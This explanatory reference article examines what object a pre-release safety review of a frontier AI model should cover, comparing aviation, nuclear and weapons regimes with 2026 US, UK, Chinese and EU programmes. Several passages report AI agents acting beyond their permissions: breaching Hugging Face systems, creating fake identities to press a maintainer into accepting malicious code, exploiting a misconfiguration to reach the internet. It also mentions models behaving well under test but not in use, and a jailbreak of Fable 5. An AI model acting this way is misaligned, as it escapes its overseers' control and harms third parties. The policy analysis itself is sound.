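# What counts as the design under review for a frontier AI model

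## What other safety reviews mean by a design, and how a frontier model is made

A safety review before release examines a specified object, called the design under review, and its result (an approval, a licence or a published finding) applies to that object. For an aircraft, a nuclear reactor or a missile, the design is mostly a set of documents, and engineers write most of them before anyone builds the thing itself.

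A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a large neural network that a developer trains on text, code and other data and then offers as a chatbot, as a component of other companies' software, or as a file that anyone can download. Since at least 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed that governments license such models, often using an approach based on that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well that approach fits. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The first condition it lists is an identifiable regulated unit. In drug regulation, that unit is the molecule, even more than the firm that makes it.

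When a developer brings a new frontier model to a reviewer who can hold back its release, the reviewer could receive a training plan, a file of many billions of numbers, that file together with the instructions and filters around it, a login to a finished product, or a dossier about the developer. People call all of these "the model", but they differ a good deal in who can change them and when.

### The design in aviation, nuclear power and weapons

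In US aviation law, the design under review is the type design. Under section 21.31 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it includes the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration and design features, a list of them, and the information on dimensions, materials and processes that defines the product's structural strength. It also includes the airworthiness limitations, such as how often an operator must inspect or replace a part, and any other data needed to judge, by comparison, the airworthiness of later products of the same type. The type design is therefore meant from the start to describe aircraft that have not been built yet.

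The British definition, in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.31 Type design*, is close to the American one but also includes methods of manufacture and assembly, so far as the product's conformity depends on them. These methods belong in the design when they determine how the product behaves. For example, two brackets with identical dimensions can differ in strength because one workshop treated the metal differently, and a drawing of their shape would not show the difference.

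The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design. The certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations with which the FAA records compliance. Individual aircraft get separate airworthiness certificates. Even the aircraft that the FAA tests is a specimen of the design. Before the test, the applicant must determine that the aircraft's materials, parts and assembly match the type design, and must submit a statement of conformity. Conformity is the match between an item and the design that a reviewer judged. After showing conformity, the applicant may not change the aircraft before the test unless the FAA authorises it.

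US nuclear law is stricter about completeness. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, known as Part 52, defines a standard design as one detailed and complete enough to support certification and usable for several units or sites "without reopening or repeating the review". A final standard design becomes a certified standard design when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. The NRC writes these certifications into Part 52 itself, and the first four (the ABWR, the System 80+, the AP600 and the AP1000) became appendices A to D (Federal Register, 2007).

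The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications; technical information* requires an application to include enough design information for the Commission to reach a final conclusion on all safety questions about the design before it grants the certification. *Contents of applications for standard design certifications; technical information*, in the parallel Part 53, states this requirement in the same words. Under Part 52, the design must cover an "essentially complete" plant, except for site-specific elements such as the cooling water intake.

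The design has a defined boundary, with written conditions for what lies outside it. The applicant postulates parameters for a site that nobody has chosen yet. For the parts of the plant that it does not ask the Commission to certify, it supplies a representative conceptual design and states the interface requirements those parts will have to meet. These requirements must be verifiable by inspection, testing or analysis. For a plant with several reactor modules, the applicant must also describe and analyse the possible operating configurations and account for the differences among them.

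An application also contains a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and argues that it is safe. Part of the argument assumes that radioactive material escapes from the core into the containment building. Using the building's expected leak rate and assumed weather conditions, the applicant must show that a person standing at the boundary of the exclusion area for any two-hour period after the release begins would receive a radiation dose of no more than 25 rem. This reasoning resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A reviewer can reject a safety case without any change to the design it is about.

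For weapons, the term for a design is "product baseline". The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) describes it as build-to documentation for hardware and software: production models, drawings, software design specifications, security controls, materials lists, manufacturing processes and the plans for qualifying the result. The guidebook is advisory, but the department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a binding instruction, requires programmes to manage technical baselines and configurations.

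A weapon programme sets an initial product baseline at the critical design review, before production. It sets the final one after a production-representative item has passed operational tests and auditors have compared the "as-built" item with its documents and resolved the discrepancies. From then on, every change goes through a formal engineering procedure. Of the three regimes, this one is closest to an AI developer's situation, because the baseline includes software and the programme corrects the record to match an object that already works. The guidebook also covers the case where the customer never receives the detailed design. If the government does not plan to control that design or buy the technical data, the guidebook recommends that the developer audit itself and set the baseline internally.

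### Five requirements

All three regimes separate the design from the units built to it. A reviewer judges a description, and someone else can later check whether a particular aircraft, plant or missile matches it. Five requirements make this division of labour possible. The list is this reference's own summary, not a regulator's.

A reviewable design is *complete*, meaning that it contains everything on which the safety judgement depends. The type design includes a list of drawings, so a reviewer can notice if one is missing. The weapons guidebook calls for finished drawings, specifications and instructions for every critical safety item by the critical design review. The reactor rules allow an applicant to leave out the water intake, provided that the applicant writes down what any acceptable intake must do.

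The design is *fixed during review*. The clearest example is the FAA's bar on changes between the showing of conformity and the test. Without such a rule, results from early in a review might describe a design that has since changed.

It is *identifiable*, meaning that two people who have never met can establish whether they are talking about the same design. According to Carpenter and Ezell, this matters because regulators learn about a drug by pooling the experience of thousands of patients, which works only if all of them took the same molecule. If incident reports about an AI system come from a dozen slightly different versions, an analyst first has to decide which reports belong together. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the law partly creates the unit of drug regulation, through categories such as the Investigational New Drug. AI's lack of an obvious natural unit is therefore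 an obstacle that a legislature could help address.

The design is *predictive of safety-relevant behaviour*. An engineer can work out what load a part will bear from the dimensions and materials in a type design, and an analyst can work out the radiation dose at the site fence from the containment's leak rate. A complete, frozen and perfectly labelled design would be of little use to a safety reviewer if nobody could connect it with what the built object does.

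The design is also *subject to controlled change*, so that a known person decides whether an alteration stays within the approval. The formal change procedure for weapons is one example, and aviation and nuclear law also have lengthy rules for altering a certified design.

These requirements conflict. The more of a system's surroundings a reviewer includes in the description, the better the description predicts behaviour, but the sooner some part of it goes out of date. The conflict is mild for an airliner because most of its parts change slowly, whereas the parts of a frontier model change over periods ranging from months to minutes.

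### How a frontier model is made

Work starts with a training plan. It sets the architecture (the layout of the network's calculations), the number of parameters, the data, the schedule of training, and usually some intention about what the developer will do to the model afterwards. It also implies a quantity of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the developer uses to train the model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For an ordinary network in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, a rule of thumb gives

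$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens},$$

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A plan for 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens comes to about $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and anyone with the plan can do that sum before the first chip switches on. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes, this is one attraction of compute for lawmakers, who have used it, against some opposition, to decide which models a law covers.

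Pre-training is the large first training run that builds the model's general abilities. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that together with the architecture determine how the model responds to an input. They begin as random values. The training software shows the network a stretch of text and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the token that really came next a probability $p$, the loss for that prediction is $-\ln p$: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software then works out how the average loss $L$ over a batch of text would respond to a slight change in each weight $w$, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

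$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Practical methods refine this rule but keep the same principle. A frontier run repeats the step a very large number of times over weeks or months. Nobody writes a weight by hand or chooses its value for what it will do.

During training, the software saves checkpoints, also called snapshots, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Developers keep them so that they can resume the run after a hardware failure, measure progress, or go back to an earlier state. One run can leave many checkpoints, each a working model with somewhat different abilities.

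Post-training, the next stage, covers all later training that changes what the model can do and how it behaves. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make well-rated attempts more likely. After pre-training alone, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training teaches it to respond as an assistant and to refuse some requests, and gives it much of its skill at long tasks.

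At some point the developer picks a checkpoint to release, and its weights are called final. Calling them final reflects a business decision, since the developer can resume training from that checkpoint the next day. Others can also train the model further if they have a copy of the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Carpenter and Ezell stress that actors all along the distribution chain can modify a system in ways that alter its risk.

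A model's weights do nothing until software runs them, and that software also affects what the model does. A system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer, or the operator who builds a service on the model, places before the user's input. It can give the model a role, forbid topics or list the tools it has. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a scaffold, a model that only produces text can run a program, read the error message and keep trying for hours. A reasoning budget limits how much intermediate work the model may write out before it answers.

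Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen inputs or outputs, and a developer can retrain them or switch them off without changing the main model. Access limits determine who may use which capabilities. A reviewer who asks for "the model with its safeguards" is therefore asking for the weights, the classifiers and the developer's access policy. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, defined a dual-use foundation model to include a model with dangerous capabilities even when users received it with technical safeguards, so for that purpose the object was the underlying model.

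A configuration is one set of weights with a given system prompt, scaffold, set of safeguards and reasoning budget. A single product may contain several configurations. A chatbot can send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, give paying users a larger reasoning budget, and test a new system prompt on a fraction of its traffic. Two people who type the same question on the same afternoon may therefore use different configurations. Developers also keep updating the product while it is on sale. An update may change a line of the prompt or replace the weights, and the product's name may stay the same in either case.

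The table shows who can change each item and what the change requires. The price of a large pre-training run is based on *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The other entries are rough orders of magnitude.

| Item | Who can change it | How quickly | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | Developer | Hours or days before the run starts; afterwards a big change may mean starting again | Staff time before the run; wasted compute afterwards |
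| Weights, by pre-training | Developer | Weeks to months | More than $100 million for a run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, at 2024 prices |
| Weights, by post-training | Developer; anyone with a copy of the weights or access to a fine-tuning service | Hours for a light fine-tune; weeks or months for a developer's full programme | Small for a light fine-tune; very large for the full programme |
| System prompt | Developer, operator | Minutes | Almost nothing |
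| Scaffold | Developer, operator, and users who can call the model from their own programs | Hours to weeks | Programmers' time |
| Reasoning budget | Developer, operator, often the user | With each request | The price of the extra computation |
| Classifiers and access limits | Developer, or whoever runs the model | Minutes to change a setting; days or weeks to train a new classifier | Nearly nothing, up to a modest training run |
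| Product as a whole | The company that offers it | At any time | Depends on the part |

Two features of the table have no good parallel in an aircraft factory. First, the weights are the most expensive item to make but are cheap to modify, and someone other than the party that paid for them can do it. Second, a developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them, and safeguards outside the weights file stay in place only if the people who download it choose to run them.

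### Reading a drawing and testing a model

Engineers draw an object before it exists, and other engineers can predict its behaviour from the drawing. Engineers still don't rely on drawings alone. Aviation rules require reliability flight tests for most new aircraft types, lasting at least 300 hours if the turbine engines are of a type that no certificated aircraft has used before and at least 150 hours otherwise. Reactor designs that achieve safety by novel means must meet extra testing requirements, and an applicant may build a prototype plant to meet them. A weapon's final baseline is set only after operational tests. But these tests check predictions that engineers have already made from the design. If a wing doesn't behave as calculated, either the calculation or the wing is wrong, and engineers can look for the fault in the drawing.

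A frontier model is made in the reverse order. Training produces the weights, and then people find out what they do. In a narrow sense the weights file is a better specification than any drawing, because together with the architecture it fixes the probability of every possible next token after every possible input. But no line in the file corresponds to "refuses to help with a nerve agent" or "can break into a bank", and a person cannot learn such facts by looking at the numbers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* expects models to have capabilities that developers cannot readily predict before building them and may not immediately know about afterwards. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of networks, but Carpenter and Ezell, writing in 2024, left open whether their methods would yield valuable insight into the behaviour of large models. Behavioural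 tests remain the main evidence, and they have known weaknesses. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, and training may teach a model to behave well under test and differently in use.

A product can go through an approval process even if its effects can't be predicted from its design. A chemist can draw a new drug molecule atom by atom without knowing whether it will damage the liver, and the FDA approves such drugs on the strength of trials. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug regulators also have a fairly well-known set of possible harms, established ways to measure them, and products similar enough for evidence to accumulate. Frontier AI is weak on each of these, though Carpenter and Ezell say that they have not shown approval to be impossible and that better testing methods could change this.

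The similarity between one product and the next bears most directly on the choice of a design under review. An engineer who alters a bracket can recalculate the load and often show that the rest of the analysis still holds, but a developer who alters the weights, the prompt or the scaffold has no comparable calculation. The earlier test results describe the earlier configuration, and the developer has to run more tests to find out how far they apply to the new one.

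## What today's pre-release programmes ask to see

A government that wants to examine a frontier model before release must decide what it will receive, who picks the version, when access begins and what happens if the model later changes. Developers in the United States and Britain give government testers access voluntarily, while China requires providers to register their services. The American documents mostly use the word "model" and leave open whether it means a checkpoint, the final weights or a finished product.

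### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold that a model must meet to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

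The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet the designation. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

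A model's weights can change a lot between development and release to partners. Suppose a developer shows the NSA a checkpoint in March, learns that it falls below the threshold, and then spends two months on reinforcement learning with hacking tasks. The order doesn't require the developer to submit the model again, and the earlier result doesn't expire.

The 30 days also end when the developer releases the model to partners, which happens before the public release. Until the public release, the developer can keep training the model, perhaps in response to what the partners report, and then sell the public a version that the government never saw. The FAA bars changes to an aircraft between the showing of conformity and the test, but the order has no equivalent rule. It doesn't mention weights, system prompts, scaffolds or safeguards either, so in practice the developer that volunteers a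 model probably chooses which version the government sees.

The order directs the NSA to benchmark models whether or not their developers join the framework, and the agency may or may not tell developers the results (Breaking Defense, 2026). If a developer declines to hand over a model, the NSA would presumably have to test the finished product as a customer, with its classifiers running. A low score could then reflect the safeguards rather than the weights. Scores also depend on the scaffold and the reasoning budget, so the same weights could score above or below the threshold.

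Outsiders cannot check how the NSA handles this. The order contains no public definition of a covered model, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a partial remedy modelled on export controls. For decades, the US government published thresholds for encryption (the length of the key in bits) while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants a similar public threshold for AI, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. That would be difficult with a capability threshold, because capabilities are hard to predict.

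### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework on time but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House went over the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to companies taking part in the process. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

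Later news has added little. In November, members of Trump's AI task force discussed the pre-release tests at a White House meeting, and participation was still voluntary, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that the three agencies have issued for developers. The practices cover incidents during training and evaluation, such as an agent bypassing its operator's controls, and include notifying the government, but they don't set rules for which version of a model a reviewer gets.

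The word "access" is vague. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he didn't say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) lists several arrangements the word could cover. The NSA could use a model through a service the company controls, run a version inside a government environment, or receive access for security testing of classified networks.

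These arrangements differ in whether the system under review can change during testing. If the NSA tests through the company's service, the company can change the weights or a classifier between tests, and the testers may not notice. A copy on government computers stays the same until someone replaces it. The agency could also ask for more than the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies in the programme may face probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.

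Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on 4 August the White House told major developers the programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A pre-release review would be simplest to define for these models, because the released object is a file and a reviewer and a user can compare their copies exactly. It would also be hardest to replace with later testing, because the developer cannot recall the file if a test goes badly. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers.

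How much the missing definition matters depends on what the review is for. Semafor's columnist argues that few people expect anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. A near-final checkpoint would be enough for that purpose, and nobody would need to show that the released model matches it. But De Mooy points out that the government could let companies say their models had completed the 30-day review. Customers would then need to know whether the model they are buying is the one the government reviewed.

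### The testing institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, runs a second, older American programme. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

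The Congressional Research Service quotes the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as covering access to "major new models" before and after public release. This is better than a single look before launch, because the institute can compare what it tested with what customers later received. However, the quoted wording doesn't define "major" or "new", or specify whether the developer or the institute decides. A one-line change to a system prompt surely doesn't produce a major new model, but another month of reinforcement learning under the same product name might.

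Testing a version with reduced safeguards shows what the weights can do if a user gets past the refusals and classifiers. Ordinary customers never receive that version, so the tests are weak evidence about whether the product's safeguards hold. Such versions can also do harm before release. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent breached some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened the model's cyber safeguards for a test inside what was supposed to be an isolated environment, Nextgov reports. A review of the finished product alone would not have covered that configuration.

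It has also become harder to learn which versions CAISI examined and what it found. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its test findings. By November the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. An institute that size could hardly retest every update from five developers, so it would have to choose among versions even if all five offered them all.

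The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models inside agents. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake online identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer rejected. A model without tools could not have done this, so the finding applies to the combination of weights, scaffold and internet access. Nextgov's account doesn't give the model versions or state whether the models were already on sale, so readers can't tell from the figure of 10 in 122 whether a particular product behaves this way.

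### GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

In June 2026, before the framework was ready, the US government intervened in two releases. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview for trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official insisted that OpenAI neither needed nor received permission. Both dates are from Hogue-Spears (2026), *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

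De Mooy uses this case to show how little has been settled about when the review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it runs out. She also reports that about 100 organisations had access by early August, with no published criteria for joining them. It is just as unclear what the government reviewed, because "GPT-5.6" names several models and neither De Mooy nor Hogue-Spears reports whether OpenAI changed their weights or safeguards during the 13-day preview. If OpenAI fixed a problem that the tests found, the public received a different configuration from the one that failed. The delay served only to collect evidence if OpenAI changed nothing.

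In the other case, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a binding export-control directive to suspend "all access" to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the suspension covered the company's own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, according to Hogue-Spears, so it switched both models off for everyone.

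According to Anthropic, the directive identified what it covered by model name and restricted who could access it, without specifying a set of weights or a particular service. The phrase "all access" is broad enough to cover both a customer's chat and an engineer's work on the weights, which would explain why the directive included employees. In practice, it affected a service that customers were already using, and Defense One reports that even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

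A jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards, seems to have prompted the directive, rather than the weights or the service as such. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, writes that another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. A developer might fix such a weakness with a new classifier and leave the weights alone. A directive that names only "Fable 5" leaves it unclear whether the repaired product would be the same object. It also doesn't cover other products with the same problem. Sexton asks whether a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, would have led to a similar order.

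The suspension lasted 18 days by Hogue-Spears's count. Mythos 5 returned first, to approved US organisations, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Sexton, the administration did not explain why it lifted the restrictions or what changes had made the model safe. Customers therefore got a model with the same name as before and no official account of whether it had changed.

### China's filing system

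China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the Chinese public, not to research or internal tools. Under Article 17, the provider of a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a government security assessment and file the service's algorithm before launch. Hogue-Spears counts 346 services filed by April 2025. The requirements are public, so a company can prepare its evidence in advance. Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the measures took effect.

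A service is easier to identify than a model under development. It has a provider, a name and an opening date, and it includes the filters and instructions that shape what users see. Reviewing the service suits the Chinese regime, which is largely about political content. It works less well for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can hold very capable weights for months without offering them to the public, and it has no duty to file until it offers them. Chinese officials seem aware of this gap. Hogue-Spears reports that the Ministry of Commerce has talked with three developers (Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai) about limiting foreign users' access to their strongest models, including those still awaiting release.

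Chinese regulators already collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls during inspections. Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing could extend the filing to advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities without a new legal theory, though it would need standards for what triggers a review. Another possible extension he lists is tighter change control after a model is retrained or given new tools. Such a rule would matter more in China than in a system that registered weights, because a provider can replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name or filing.

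### Proposals for mandatory review

Several American proposals would make voluntary access mandatory. Sexton wants a mandatory review of frontier models, defined by training volume and capability, to determine whether each is safe to release. Evaluations would run throughout development and after release, and decisions to block or release a model would be time-bound and, where possible, reversible. This partly accounts for the fact that models change, but Sexton doesn't specify which version a clearance would apply to, or which changes would suspend it.

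The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, has a clearer rule. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before first releasing it, and again before deploying it after "substantial modifications". The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

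The bill thus covers both the model and documents about it, and it requires review of some later versions. How well this works depends on what counts as substantial. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described it as requiring reviews before "new versions" go out. Applied literally, that wording would cover far more updates, and a developer that ships a new version every few weeks would nearly always have one under review.

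The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, relies on private auditors. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. The bill may still change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its two sponsors was reworking it by December.

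The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, opposes any mandatory regime. He told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its process, and he prefers a flexible structure for exchanging information. His objection is stronger against rules that fix a list of dangerous capabilities or a compute figure than against a requirement to record which version a reviewer tested and report when it changes, because that record would stay useful however fast the models improved.

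In the table, "blank" means that neither the public text nor the accounts named above supply an answer.

| Programme or action | Object named | Moment of access or action | Rule on later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | "Model(s) under development" for designation; "covered frontier models" for access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Blank |
| Framework of August 2026 | Blank, except that it excludes open-weight models | Blank, beyond the order's 30 days | Blank |
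| CAISI agreements | "Major new models" in the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements; some versions have reduced safeguards | Before and after public release | Blank, beyond access after release |
| UK AISI tests | Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models | Blank | Blank |
| GPT-5.6 preview | A model name | Limited preview from 26 June; broad release on 9 July | Blank |
| Fable 5 directive | Two model names, and all access to them by foreign nationals | Three days after launch | Blank |
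| China's filing system | A service offered to the public, with its algorithm | Before the service opens | Blank; Hogue-Spears lists tighter change control as a possible addition |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Covered models, with information on training, tests and deployment plans | Before first release, for 30 days and possibly 30 more | New review after "substantial modifications" |
| Third Way proposal | Frontier models, by training volume and capability | During development, before release and afterwards | Continuing evaluation; trigger for a new decision blank |

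## Reviewing the training plan and the training run

Most of these programmes begin once a developer has a model to show. A reviewer who wanted to start earlier could ask for the training plan or watch the training run.

The training plan describes what the developer intends to do. For a review, it would need to cover the data and its origin, the architecture, the compute budget, the planned post-training, and the stopping rules (the results or events at which staff will pause or end the run). The training run is what the developer's machines actually did. Its logs record the loss at each step, the data in the order the network received it, hardware failures, and the checkpoints engineers returned to. For reinforcement learning, the logs also include transcripts of the model's attempts at each task and their scores.

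Almost any long training run departs from its plan. Engineers drop a bad batch of data, or the loss jumps and they return to an earlier checkpoint with a smaller step size. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes a government database that would hold much of the information about a run: the compute used in training, retraining and post-training, the amount, type and provenance of the data, a high-level description of the architecture, and general details of the hardware. Developers would register a model before deployment, so the entry could describe a run that had already finished. Such an entry would help a regulator understand how the model was made, but it would come too late to prevent harm during training.

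### Why review training at all

The argument for choosing this object has three premises, and they are not equally strong.

A training plan can be reviewed before the hazard exists. If a reviewer objects to a plan, the developer loses some staff time, whereas an objection to a finished model can waste a training run that cost more than $100 million. Developers have sometimes delayed training runs. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and its own safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident.

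The premise is fully true only of pre-training, which starts from random numbers. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already works and may already be dangerous. When OpenAI held its large run, it had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's risk framework.

Another premise is that the training plan is the closest thing an AI model has to a blueprint. The plan resembles the description of manufacturing processes in an aircraft's type design, but it has no counterpart to the drawings. It describes how to make a model whose relevant properties nobody has specified. Two runs of the same plan with different random starting values would also produce different weights.

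The last premise is that some harm can occur before any release, and events in 2026 support it well. In the Hugging Face breach of July, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test and reached production systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's "most severe" incident to date, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The model was unreleased, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A review in the last 30 days before release could easily have come too late.

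However, the agents were taking a test, so a reviewer would have learned nothing useful about this risk from the pre-training schedule alone and would have needed a description of the test environment and its network connections. A later incident was closer to training. In September, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. InfoCom describes an agent reaching a public chatbot during a training task, which seems to be the same event. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

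Companies' formal risk procedures don't always cover the training stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under EU and Californian law, applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally. The assessment applies to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. Under that wording, a model still in training falls outside the procedure.

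### Compute thresholds and the EU notification

The European Union already requires developers to tell a regulator about some models before training ends. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when those duties begin. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

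The Commission reasons that a provider allocates computers well before a large training run, so the provider can know in advance whether the model will cross the compute threshold. It expects the provider to estimate the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after learning this. If the estimate falls short, the provider should track actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold.

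The notice should contain, in particular, the compute estimate to two significant figures (such as $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP) and an account of how the provider arrived at it. A provider that wants to contest the classification also has to report the capabilities it has achieved or expects, including benchmark forecasts. The Commission strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the data processing, the training techniques and the tools it expects the model to use as well. The regulator thus sees something like a full training plan mainly from developers who claim that their model is not among the most advanced, since those who accept the classification can send little more than the compute estimate.

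Notifying the Commission does not start a waiting period. A provider could finish its compute estimate on Monday, begin training on Tuesday and notify the Commission the following week. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk covers training, because the Commission treats the model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, but no official has to approve the plan first. The notification is only meant to let the Commission know that a model is coming, so a compute estimate is enough.

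American texts have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for general-purpose models. Its reporting duties covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, so they could apply at the planning stage. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same figure. Its final version also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable assessment using market prices at the start of training.

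*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that crossing the EU compute threshold is enough to put a model in the stricter class, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for its capabilities or impact. The provisional definition in the American order, by contrast, used compute as the only test.

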